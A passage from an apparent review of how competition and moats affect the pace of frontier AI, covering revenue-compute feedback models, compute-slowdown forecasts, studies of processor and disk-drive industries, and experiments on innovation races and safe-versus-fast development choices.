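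### From capability to revenue to compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. Their simpler models hold compute fixed. In a richer model, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. The revenue can be a whole economy's or a single firm's, but the model has no rival firms.

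Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. Greater capability can raise revenue, which can pay for more compute. If a developer spends a constant share of its revenue on compute, this loop can sustain an acceleration by itself only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles revenue, which would require each point to raise revenue by roughly 15 percent.

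Revenue has help from two other loops. Better AI makes research more productive, and revenue also pays for the compute that researchers use in experiments. With Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, and leaving out the role of data, their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes

$$6.5a + 6.5b + 6.5bs > 1$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the proportional increases in research effort and in revenue from one more point of capability, and $s$ is compute's share of research spending. Capability rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

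Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even if it were right, $a$ would be only about 0.09. Nobody has a good estimate of $b$. Suppose $b$ is 8 percent for a developer with a strong moat and 3 percent for one with a weak moat, and that compute makes up half of research spending.

| Contribution to acceleration | Strong moat | Weak moat |
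|---|---|---|
| AI helps with research | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Revenue pays for training compute | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Revenue pays for research compute | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Progress would keep accelerating if the developer had a strong moat, but with a weak one it would gradually slow unless the developer hired more researchers or raised more money from investors.

Low prices don't necessarily make $b$ smaller. If competition halved a developer's revenue at every level of capability, each improvement would still raise revenue by the same percentage, so the loop would be as strong as before. The developer could afford only half as much compute at each level, which would set it back six months if its compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year. The loop weakens when rivals match improvements so quickly that customers don't pay much more for them.

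The revenue of one successful developer can also make the loop look stronger than it is. A developer that improves while its rivals stand still may win many of their customers. If all developers improve at the same rate, none wins customers from the others, and their total revenue grows only as fast as the market. An estimate of $b$ from a developer that was taking customers from others would therefore be too high for the industry as a whole.

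Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI developers' budgets depend mostly on what investors expect, not on current revenue. The feedback from a developer's advances to its budget therefore depends on how those advances change investors' expectations, including expectations about lasting advantages over competitors.

### How long slower compute growth delays a milestone

Suppose a milestone requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. If compute grows by a factor of $g_C$ a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of $g_A$, the time in years is

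$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln g_C + \ln g_A}$$

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year. These trends continue in the first row of the table, while compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year in the other rows.

| Scenario | Compute growth | Algorithmic growth | Months to milestone |
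|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 4x a year | 3x a year | 33 |
| Compute slows | 2x | 3x | 46 |
| Compute slows, ideas spread faster | 2x | 4x | 40 |
| Compute slows, and so do algorithms | 2x | 1.7x | 67 |
| Both slow, ideas spread faster | 2x | 2x | 60 |

If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing threefold a year, slower compute growth delays the milestone by 13 months. Faster spillovers between developers could halve this delay by raising algorithmic growth to fourfold a year. Eliminating the delay would require sixfold growth, with efficiency doubling every 4.6 months instead of every 7.6.

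Better algorithms may depend on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If they do, the delay is much longer. In the fourth row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, so the milestone takes twice as long. The same proportional boost from spillovers then recovers only about 7 of the 33 months lost.

Developers order computing capacity well in advance, so compute growth might not fall for a year. In that case, if algorithms were unaffected, the delay would be 8 months instead of 13.

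Weak moats could cause both changes in the table, since easy copying may discourage investment while spreading ideas. But distillation alone wouldn't make up for the lost compute, because it doesn't make the leader's next model cheaper to develop.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model like the one in the fourth row to estimate delays. They note that OpenAI's research compute and AI's time horizon both grew exponentially at steady rates until 2025. If algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A fall from fourfold to twofold annual growth is such a halving, because compute that doubles every year takes two years to quadruple. If progress also depends on human researchers, and OpenAI keeps hiring at its past rate, the growth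 rate of the time horizon falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, the model's forecast is that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. Reaching 80 percent reliability on these tasks is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute slows. The 2029 and 2033 dates both extend a trend that ended in 2025, so the difference between them is more informative than either date.

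Whitfill and colleagues test part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rise with compute roughly as the model predicts, but the gains may shrink for the largest models. If this pattern is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. The estimate of algorithmic progress is also very uncertain, at 3.5-fold a year with a 95 percent confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

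In the model, OpenAI's progress comes from its own compute, but in reality some of its ideas came from other developers. If OpenAI slowed down while its rivals didn't, it could still learn from their experiments, so the delay would be shorter than the model predicts. If weak moats reduced investment across the industry, there would be fewer new ideas to learn from.

Developers might also respond to a shortage of compute by hiring more researchers. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers similarly expect that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will partly make up for it.

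Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude the possibility that AI researchers could keep accelerating software progress without more chips, which would make compute matter less. The AI Futures Project allows for this, and in most of its simulations software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI. But software research in its model still needs compute for experiments, so a shortage of chips can slow it too.

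### Whether automated research would lengthen leads

If AI takes over much of AI research, the capability gap between leader and follower could widen even if the imitation lag stays the same. Suppose one developer automates its research four months before its rival and then progresses three times as fast. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, it remains four months behind, but the capability gap is three times as large as before.

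The leader's advantage would grow if it kept its best AI models for its own research. Developers already use their models extensively in their own work. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A leader that uses a better model internally before selling it can make discoveries that its rivals can't yet make. If those discoveries lead to an even better model, its advantage compounds.

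Followers could catch up faster if they could buy access to the leader's model for their own research, distil it, or copy its methods. A shortage of compute would also help them. If the leader's AI researchers already have more ideas than its chips can test, adding more researchers would bring little benefit, and a follower with as many chips as the leader could make nearly as much progress.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models when such a lead would last. The competitors are two economic blocs, such as countries, and not companies. Write $x$ for the leader's advantage in AI technology and $z$ for its advantage in deployment, meaning how widely its economy uses AI. After any initial head start has ended, and if hardware is plentiful, these change according to

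$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

A negative $\lambda_x$ means that the technology gap tends to close as ideas spread. A positive one means that the lead feeds on itself, because better AI makes AI research faster. The term $\lambda_z$ does the same for deployment. Wider use of AI generates experience that improves the technology, at rate $\beta$, and better technology encourages wider use, at rate $\rho$. The lead shrinks if

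$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

So a lead can last even if ideas spread, as long as deployment and technology reinforce each other strongly enough.

Hardware shortages can slow the leader but don't always remove its lead. A richer bloc can buy more chips, use AI more widely, learn from that use and become richer still, much as a single developer can spend revenue on compute that brings in more revenue. Frictions in financial markets delay the effect on incomes.

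Sytsma runs thousands of simulations with different values for these forces. The lead widens in about four fifths of them. Between 39 and 62 percent end with the leader at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how easily capital moves. Self-reinforcing research is present in 96 percent of these extreme cases, and nearly all of the rest depend on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

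These percentages reflect the values that Sytsma chose to include and aren't forecasts. The simulations draw $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60 percent of them use a positive value, and any positive value in that range widens the lead. Sytsma reaches the upper limit by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the overall quality of technology, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage remains after rivals have copied what they can. If only a twentieth remained, the limit would be about 0.1. The model therefore assumes how easily rivals can copy the leader, which is what people who disagree about moats most need to know.

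The lower limit may not suit AI companies either. With $\lambda_x$ at −0.30, Sytsma's fastest rate of catching up, a technology lead would take 2.3 years to halve by itself, while leading AI developers often match each other within months. Suppose a deployment lead would halve in two years and $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.5. The leader still pulls away at Sytsma's fastest rate. If a technology lead instead halved every six months, $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ would be about 0.48, more than $\beta\rho$ at 0.25, and the lead would shrink.

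A lasting lead wouldn't necessarily speed up frontier progress. It would help the leader earn revenue and pay for compute, but in the step-by-step model of innovation, a leader puts in less effort than firms that are level with each other. Sytsma's blocs invest according to fixed rules, so they can't respond to a safe lead by easing off or to falling behind by spending more.

### What the forecasts can't separate

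None of these forecasts can show whether weak moats speed up frontier AI. They extend past growth in compute and algorithms, which took place while developers were competing and copying one another, so they assume that competition will continue to have whatever effect it has had so far. The forecasts can estimate the consequences of slower investment, but applying them to competition requires a separate estimate of how competition affects investment.

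Gan's model includes rival labs but not the effect of revenue on compute, while the model by Cunningham and colleagues includes that effect but no rivals. A model that combined the two would have to make each developer's revenue depend on its own and its rivals' capabilities, and let ideas spread between developers after a delay.

It would also need data that developers mostly don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. They also want estimates of how the cost of raising money changes when a developer's models improve. To measure the effect of moats, researchers would have to know how that cost changes when a *rival's* models improve.

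## Statistical studies of other industries

To predict how competition affects AI, forecasters would need to know how research responds when rivals get stronger. Economists have tried to measure this in older industries, which have decades of records on prices, profits and products. Some studies compare many industries with different amounts of competition. Others estimate how a single industry would have developed with different competitors.

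### British industries and the inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, tested the simpler step-by-step model, in which innovation rises with competition and then falls. Their data cover 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. The sample includes companies whose names begin with A to L and all those with large research budgets. To measure innovation, they counted the companies' American patents, weighting each by how often later patents cited it.

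They measured competition by profit margins. For each industry and year, they took companies' average operating profit, after the cost of capital, as a share of sales and subtracted it from 1. An industry with a 10 percent margin therefore scores 0.9, and one with no profit scores 1. The median score was 0.95. If $c$ is this score, their preferred estimate of the expected number of weighted patents is

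$$\ln(\text{patents}) = 387.46\,c - 204.55\,c^2 + \text{industry and year effects}$$

The industry effects account for some industries always patenting more than others, and the year effects account for booms and recessions. The curve peaks at a margin of about 5 percent. According to the equation, an industry with a 10 percent margin would produce 36 percent fewer patents than it would at the peak, and one with a 2 percent margin would produce 20 percent fewer. A straight line fitted to the same data slopes upwards, which may be why earlier studies that fitted only a straight line found that competition increased innovation.

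Innovation can also affect competition, since a company with a successful new product may earn a higher margin. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in competition that had little obvious connection with innovation. These came from Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, the European single market and the remedies that Britain's competition authority imposed on industries such as brewing and telecoms. The curve hardly changed. The test also used other variables, including imports and productivity in American and French industries, so the result doesn't rest on the policy changes alone.

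The data fit two further predictions of the model. More competitive industries had wider productivity gaps between the leading firm and the others, and the inverted U was higher and steeper in industries where firms were close in productivity. If frontier AI followed this pattern, its pace would be unusually sensitive to increases or decreases in competition.

Research spending also has an inverted-U relationship with competition, but the relationship is not statistically significant because few British companies reported their research spending before 1990.

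Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reanalysed the patent data. The original equation can't represent a benefit from competition that levels off without reversing. Gelman instead fitted two joined lines, each free to slope up or down, and found a probability of over 99 percent that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. But this result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Each industry has only about 20 yearly observations, too few to establish a separate curve for most of them. Even an accurate average over steel, clothing and telecoms may therefore be a poor guide to AI.

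Gelman also objects that the equation compares patents with margins in the same year, although research takes time. Five-year averages in the original study also produce an inverted U, which partly addresses this objection. The more basic concern is that patents and profit margins may not be good measures of innovation and competition.

### American data and a change of sign

Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, repeated the analysis with American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. To separate competition's effect on innovation from the reverse, Hashmi used changes in exchange rates, which make foreign products cheaper or more expensive for American buyers.

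A 2011 draft of Hashmi's study had reached the opposite conclusion, that more competition was associated with more innovation. The draft covered 7,789 companies in 116 industries from 1976 to 2001, and it used several measures of foreign competition where the published article used exchange rates.

Hashmi's explanation for the difference between the two countries also changed. In the draft, Hashmi assumes that American firms were technologically closer to one another than British firms were. In the published article, Hashmi assumes the opposite. Hashmi reports some support in the data for each assumption, though the draft gives the same average productivity gap for both countries. Because the relationship can change sign between versions of one study, it is weak evidence for either view of competition.

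American industries in the draft had an average margin of 24 percent, compared with 5 percent in Britain. If the two figures are comparable, most American industries were well below the level of competition at which British innovation peaked, so the British curve predicts that more competition would have increased their innovation. The draft's results fit that prediction, but the published article's results don't.

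Hashmi's draft also cites two studies of foreign competition. Bloom and colleagues followed half a million firms in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007 and found that competition from Chinese imports increased research spending, patenting and productivity. Gorodnichenko and colleagues used a survey of more than 11,500 firms in 27 emerging markets and found that foreign competition encouraged innovation. Cheap imports may threaten a firm's older products more than its newest ones, which gives it a reason to develop more advanced products. An AI developer has less to gain from developing a more advanced model if rivals soon match its newest one.

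### Intel without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies PC processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD made 95 percent of sales. The industry had much in common with frontier AI. Its few competitors spent heavily on research (11 percent of revenue at Intel and 20 percent at AMD). Standard tests could measure product performance directly, and processor speed doubled about every seven quarters. Each firm also had licences to use much of the other's technology.

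Intel had a serious rival throughout the period the data cover, so Goettler and Gordon couldn't directly compare its progress with and without AMD. Instead, they built a *structural model*, which represents the choices that buyers and firms make, and used it to simulate the industry without AMD.

The study begins with a model of how computer owners and processor makers behave. Each quarter, owners compare the processors on sale with the one they have, and either buy or wait for something better or cheaper. Each firm chooses a price and a research budget, taking its rival's likely choices into account. If its research succeeds, its best processor becomes 20 percent faster. A larger budget makes success more likely, and a firm that is behind succeeds more easily because it can learn from the leader.

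Goettler and Gordon then looked for the preferences and research productivity that made the simulated industry resemble the real one in 15 respects, such as average prices and the rate of progress. With the values that fit best, a buyer would pay \$51 more for a processor that is 20 percent faster, assuming it lasts four years, and \$194 more for an Intel processor than for an equally fast one from AMD.

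They then removed AMD, left buyers' preferences and Intel's research productivity unchanged, and calculated what Intel would do. This represents a world in which AMD never existed, not one in which Intel bought it. They also simulated a second Intel in AMD's place, and a planner who maximizes the total benefit to buyers and firms. The last column of the table converts their results into the time processor speed takes to double.

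| Simulated industry | Average price | Research spending per quarter | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $194 | $0.83bn | 19.0 months |
| Intel alone | $297 | $1.67bn | 18.3 months |
| Two equal Intels | $147 | $0.65bn | 22.8 months |
| Planner | $44 | $6.67bn | 13.1 months |

Without AMD, Intel would have innovated 4.2 percent faster. It would have charged about 50 percent more and spent twice as much on research as the two firms did together, but it would have reached each doubling only about three weeks sooner. If AMD had been Intel's equal, price competition would have reduced the return on research so much that progress would have been 16 percent slower than it actually was.

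In another simulation, Intel has part of the market to itself and competes with AMD for the rest. Innovation is fastest when Intel has half the market to itself, at 4.8 percent above the rate with open competition. It is slightly slower when Intel has the whole market to itself.

The difference between one firm and two is small enough that other assumptions could easily outweigh it. A standard statistical test also rejects the model. Goettler and Gordon say this is typical of structural models because real industries are too complicated to match exactly.

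### Competing with old processors

Goettler and Gordon attribute the result to the durability of processors. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so even without AMD, Intel would have had to compete with the processors it had already sold. An owner who kept an old processor paid Intel nothing, so Intel would have given up little existing profit by releasing a better one. Without AMD, high prices would also have made each upgrade more profitable.

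The result would reverse if enough people were buying their first computer. These buyers have no old processor to keep using, so a monopolist has less need to improve its product. The result would also reverse, by a small margin, if firms set prices without considering that sales today reduce later sales.

Durability doesn't always favour the monopolist, however. When Goettler and Gordon also let processors lose performance as they age, innovation falls under both monopoly and competition, but faster with two firms. Buyers who will replace a processor sooner care less about which firm's product is better, so each firm gains less by being ahead.

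Most AI customers rent access to a model. A developer with little competition could keep collecting fees for last year's model, so it would have more to lose by replacing it than Intel did. The number of AI users is also growing quickly, so many customers are first-time buyers. Both differences make competition more likely to speed up AI than it was to speed up processors. Open-weight models have the opposite effect, because a customer can keep running a downloaded model without paying its developer. Like old processors still in use, they would give even a dominant AI developer some reason to keep improving its models.

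Buyers' preferences also matter in the model. Two firms innovate faster than one if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, because a small lead in quality then wins many customers. Processor buyers were far from having these preferences. AI customers seem divided, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models while many software developers have moved to open models.

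### Learning from the leader

Goettler and Gordon's simulations also show how the ease of catching up affects the frontier. They use two identical firms modeled on Intel and vary how much a firm that is behind can learn from the leader.

| How easily the follower learns | Pace compared with Intel alone |
|---|---|
| As easily as in the real industry | 20% slower |
| 40 percent as easily | 11% faster |
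| Not at all | 30% slower |

When the follower can catch up easily, neither firm gains much from a lead. When the follower can't learn from the leader at all, both firms invest heavily at first, but one eventually falls so far behind that it stops trying, and the leader then invests less.

As in the step-by-step model of innovation, progress is fastest with moderate copying. Goettler and Gordon add evidence from an actual industry, where copying appears to have been easier than the level that would have made progress fastest. But they didn't directly observe how easily AMD and Intel learned from each other. They inferred it mainly from how close the two firms' processors stayed in performance, and firms can also stay close because they happen to make similar discoveries.

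### Established firms and newcomers in disk drives

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) uses a structural model to study why established makers of hard disk drives adopted smaller drives more slowly than new firms did. The study covers 1981 to 1998, when 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch ones in desktop computers. Igami finds that established firms' reluctance to displace their own products explains at least 57 percent of the difference.

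Igami's 2013 draft, whose estimates differ slightly, reports that over several generations of drives, only about half of established firms ever made the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. This could mean that large, old firms are bad at innovating. To find out, Igami estimated how many sales new drives took from old ones, then how profits depended on the number of firms making each kind, and finally which adoption costs would best explain when firms actually entered, switched or left.

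Established firms had a cost advantage. Adopting the new drives cost them about \$2.0 billion, compared with \$4.6 billion for a newcomer. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the newcomer's includes the cost of entering the industry, and the newcomer could recover about \$4.0 billion by leaving.

Igami then removed one incentive at a time. In the draft's main simulation, the share of established firms that had adopted the new drives was on average 10.3 percentage points below the share of newcomers. When Igami split each established firm into two independent companies, one for old drives and one for new, the gap fell to 5.3 points. When firms ignored how their decisions affected rivals, it rose to 16.5 points. Established firms therefore hurried to adopt the new drives before their rivals, but not enough to overcome the replacement effect.

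These figures compare two groups of firms, so they don't show whether competition made the new drives appear sooner. In another simulation in the draft, which tests this more directly, a monopolist would have introduced the 3.5-inch drive in 1986, when demand was beginning to take off. In reality, the Scottish company Rodime was producing it in volume in 1983. If the simulation is right, competition brought the new drive forward by about three years. A planner would also have waited until 1986, because the early drives had too few buyers to justify the cost.

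Rivalry encouraged adoption only up to a point. In the simulation that follows the industry's actual history, an established firm's chance of adopting in a given year rises to 37 percent in 1988, when the market is about to expand. It then drops to 1 percent, because about a dozen firms already make the new drives and another couldn't expect to recover its costs.

Igami also asks what would have happened if the law had blocked imitation. Rodime surprised the industry in 1986 by obtaining a patent on the idea of a 3.5-inch drive, though an American appeals court later rejected some of the patent's claims. Igami simulates a market in which everyone knows from the start that only the first firms to adopt can make the new drives. Seven of the eleven established firms adopt immediately, in 1981, and no other firm follows. Protection from later imitators brings innovation forward but reduces the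 number of innovators. Igami's model covers only one change of technology, so it can't show whether having fewer firms would have delayed the next one.

The disk drive results have important limits. The industry had already agreed on future drive sizes, and firms only had to decide when to make them. Innovation in Igami's study is therefore closer to an AI developer adopting a known method than discovering a new one. The draft also gives no standard errors for the adoption costs, which depend heavily on how much firms value future profits. Under the different assumptions Igami tries, a newcomer's cost ranges from \$1.4 billion to \$8.7 billion.

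Igami and Uetake (2016) studied the same industry between 1996 and 2015, as mergers and failures reduced it from about a dozen firms to three. In their draft, the relationship between competition and innovation resembles a plateau, meaning that over some range, one firm more or less makes little difference to innovation. The shape varies over time and with firms' productivity. Their simulations suggest that regulators should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain, but that advice also reflects how mergers affect prices and the value of firms.

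### What carries over to frontier AI

The British study's measure of competition doesn't work well for companies with very large research costs. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 would give it a score of about 1.04, where 1 means perfect competition, even though the loss came from research spending, not low prices. The British curve therefore can't show whether frontier AI has more or less competition than would produce the fastest progress.

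Large fixed costs also make it important to know how much extra spending speeds up progress. Goettler and Gordon's planner spends four times as much on research as Intel alone and makes progress 39 percent faster. In Gan's equation for AI labs, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. The processor model may understate the benefit of extra spending, because it allows each firm at most one 20 percent improvement a quarter. But if returns to AI research were similar to those in the processor model, a secure developer's higher profits would speed up the frontier only a little. Those profits would matter more if the developer couldn't afford its next training run without them. The processor model doesn't cover that case, because neither firm ever runs out of money.

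The disk drive industry could support about a dozen firms before another entrant would expect to lose money. Training a frontier model costs far more relative to a new entrant's revenue, so AI would probably reach this limit with fewer firms. Investors can delay the limit's effect by funding several developers that each hope to become the leader.

Imitation is faster in AI than it was in processors. The widest gap between Intel's and AMD's products was about five improvements of 20 percent, or roughly two years of progress at the industry's average rate, while leading AI developers often match one another within months. This makes them more like the hypothetical pair of equal Intels, whose progress was 20 percent slower than a monopolist's, than like Intel and AMD. But the monopolist in that comparison had to persuade owners of old processors to buy again, and an AI monopolist that rented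 out its models would face less of that pressure. Determining which difference matters more would require estimates of how AI customers weigh quality against price and how readily they switch.

None of these industries is a good guide to research that speeds up further research. In the processor and disk drive models, a better product earns more money but doesn't make the next one easier to develop. If a better AI model makes the next one easier to develop, a small lead could grow until followers gave up, as they do in Goettler and Gordon's simulation without learning. The leader in that simulation then slows down because it has no rival left to beat and each improvement is as hard as the last. An AI leader might not slow down, because its next improvement would be easier.

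## Experiments with people in simulated races

In the industries that economists have studied, firms with close rivals also differed from other firms in their products, customers and luck. An experimenter can remove these differences by randomly assigning people to more or less competitive versions of the same game. The experimenter also sets the payoff for each outcome, whereas Goettler and Gordon had to estimate what a faster processor was worth to Intel.

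The experiments usually pair two people who act as rival companies. In every round, each person decides how much to spend on research or how fast to go. At the end, they exchange their points for cash.

### Competition between level rivals

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2018) turned the step-by-step model of innovation into a game. Most participants were students in Zurich. In each period, one member of a pair could buy a chance of moving up one technological step. A chance of $p$ cost $600p^2$ points, so a 20 percent chance cost 24 points and a 40 percent chance cost 96.

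A player who was ahead earned 200 points a period, and a player who was behind earned nothing. Competition changed only what tied players earned. They split the 200 points equally without competition and earned nothing under full competition. To represent copying, the experiment also gave players who were behind a free 30 percent chance of catching up on each turn.

In one experiment, 86 people chose how much they would invest if they started level and how much if they started one step behind. The computer then picked their position. The long version of the game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each period, and the short version had an 80 percent chance. The table shows how full competition changed the chance of success that players bought in the first period.

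| Starting position | Long game | Short game |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Up 10 percentage points (35%) | Up 6 points (28%) |
| Behind | Down 6 points (20%) | Down 11 points (42%) |

The step-by-step model predicts both responses. In the long game, competition did less to discourage players who were behind, because they had more time to catch up and then take the lead.

These two responses push the pace in opposite directions, so a second experiment measured their combined effect. It involved 118 people, who took turns to invest over 50 periods and could build leads of any length. Full competition reduced the share of time that players were level by about 10 percentage points. But the frontier still moved about 15 percent further, with the leading player reaching 13.5 steps on average instead of 11.7. With an intermediate level of competition, the average was 12.2, so there was no sign of the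 inverted U.

The experiment is unusually direct evidence that competition can speed up the frontier, but it tested only one kind of competition. A leader earned 200 points a period in every version, so competition never reduced the reward for being ahead. The chance of free copying also stayed at 30 percent, so the experiment can't show what happens when faster imitation shortens a lead.

Participants also seem to have spent more than the possible winnings justified. In the short game with full competition, players who were behind spent at least 13.5 points on average for about a 15 percent chance of catching up. Catching up paid nothing in that period, and the game had only a 20 percent chance of continuing. Even if catching up had guaranteed 200 points in every later period, a 15 percent chance of it would have been worth only 7.5 points. Some players may have misunderstood the odds or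 simply wanted to win.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues also cite experiments that define competition differently. Isaac and Reynolds (1988) varied the number of people in a patent race. Each person invested less when there were more contestants, but the group invested more in total, as in Loury's model. Sacco and Schmutzler (2011) varied how similar the firms' products were and found that investment was lowest when competition was moderate, a U-shaped pattern rather than an inverted U.

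### Do leaders or close rivals work hardest?

Harris and Vickers predicted that a leader works harder than a follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Daniel Zizzo tested this experimentally in a 2002 paper, *Racing with Uncertainty*, and found little support for the theory. Leaders invested no more than followers who were only slightly behind, and changes in the gap mostly didn't affect effort in the way the theory predicted. Level players did invest more near the end, but players generally invested more as they progressed, whether they were ahead, level or behind.

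*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) describes an experiment on a race with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the rules determine whether players keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader and total research falls. Participants responded much less to the rules than the theory predicted, and most versions of the race tended towards entrenched leadership. A 2008 version of the study reports that investment was highest when rivals were close. Breitmoser and colleagues explain this mostly by allowing for players' mistakes, without assuming that players wanted to beat each other for its own sake.

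A close race can therefore increase competitors' effort but may not stay close. If AI developers behaved like these participants, the leading labs might not stay as close as they are now.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 races among 94 people in Montreal. Players needed 16 points of knowledge to win a prize of 20 units of experimental money. In each round they could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each also received a free point from the other's research.

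According to the theory, two players who both start at zero should buy two points every round and finish in six rounds. If one starts two points ahead, the other should give up, and the leader should then buy only one point a round and take 14 rounds, more than twice as long.

Players invested most when they were level. In the longer races, they bought an average of 1.65 points a round when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. This order fits the theory, and many followers gave up. Others kept investing when they were well behind, although the theory predicts that they would buy nothing. Leaders also invested more than predicted. The theory implies that each player's ten races would take about 80 rounds in total, but the number of decisions in the data implies about 51.

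Persisting was unprofitable for these followers, because players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. But it helped the races finish sooner through the free points, and perhaps also by keeping leaders under pressure. A model that assumes followers will quit as soon as they can't expect a profit may therefore underestimate how much rivalry speeds up progress.

Players also invested more after a round in which they received a free point. Kassab and Xie interpret this as evidence that spillovers encourage research. But players received free points only when both had invested, and people who invest in one round may be inclined to invest in the next regardless. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give free points at random.

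Cooperation seems harder to maintain near the end of a race. In an experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie summarise, players could choose to do their research together. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who didn't, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

### Choosing between safe and fast development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave people a choice between speed and safety. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

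Each participant represented a company and played against one other participant. In each round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company that went furthest won 100 points, and tied companies got 50 each.

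A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, for example, a winner who made unsafe choices half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Average steps per round |
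|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 1.32 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 1.28 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.28 |

The last column follows from the shares of unsafe choices. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent slowed development by only about 3 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose safe development more often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) had modeled a similar race in *To regulate or not* and found that safe development would prevail only if the risk was above about 78 percent, a threshold that lies between the 60 and 90 percent versions. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

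The difference between 10 percent and the higher risks is also uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version later and ran all three versions on different dates, with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent version but only 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The effect of risk is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

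The payoffs help explain why people kept choosing speed. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose safe development tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the race with a setback risk of only 10 percent and can expect about 99 points. If both choose unsafe development every time, each can expect only about 7 points.

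The rival's choice in the previous round was the strongest predictor of unsafe development in the main analysis. A player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development had about a 65 percent chance if the rival had just chosen it. Part of this association may reflect lasting differences between pairs of players. In another analysis that allows for such differences, the association is weaker and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

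The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, being one step further behind was associated with a higher chance of an unsafe choice, for example 57 percent instead of 50. This result is barely statistically significant, and loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After both had chosen unsafe development, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against treating the associations as causal.

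Falling behind may also have changed behaviour because of how the game assigned risk. A player who was certain to lose could earn an extra 1.4 points a round from unsafe development with no risk of a setback. In Gan's model, by contrast, a catastrophe at one lab harms every lab, so a follower still has a reason to be careful.

Every participant had exactly one rival, and the reward for winning was always the same. The experiment therefore tests how a participant's position in a race might affect speed, but not whether more rivals, smaller profits or faster copying would make development faster. No one developed the technology alone, so the experiment also can't show how much of the participants' speed came from having a rival.

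### From participants to companies

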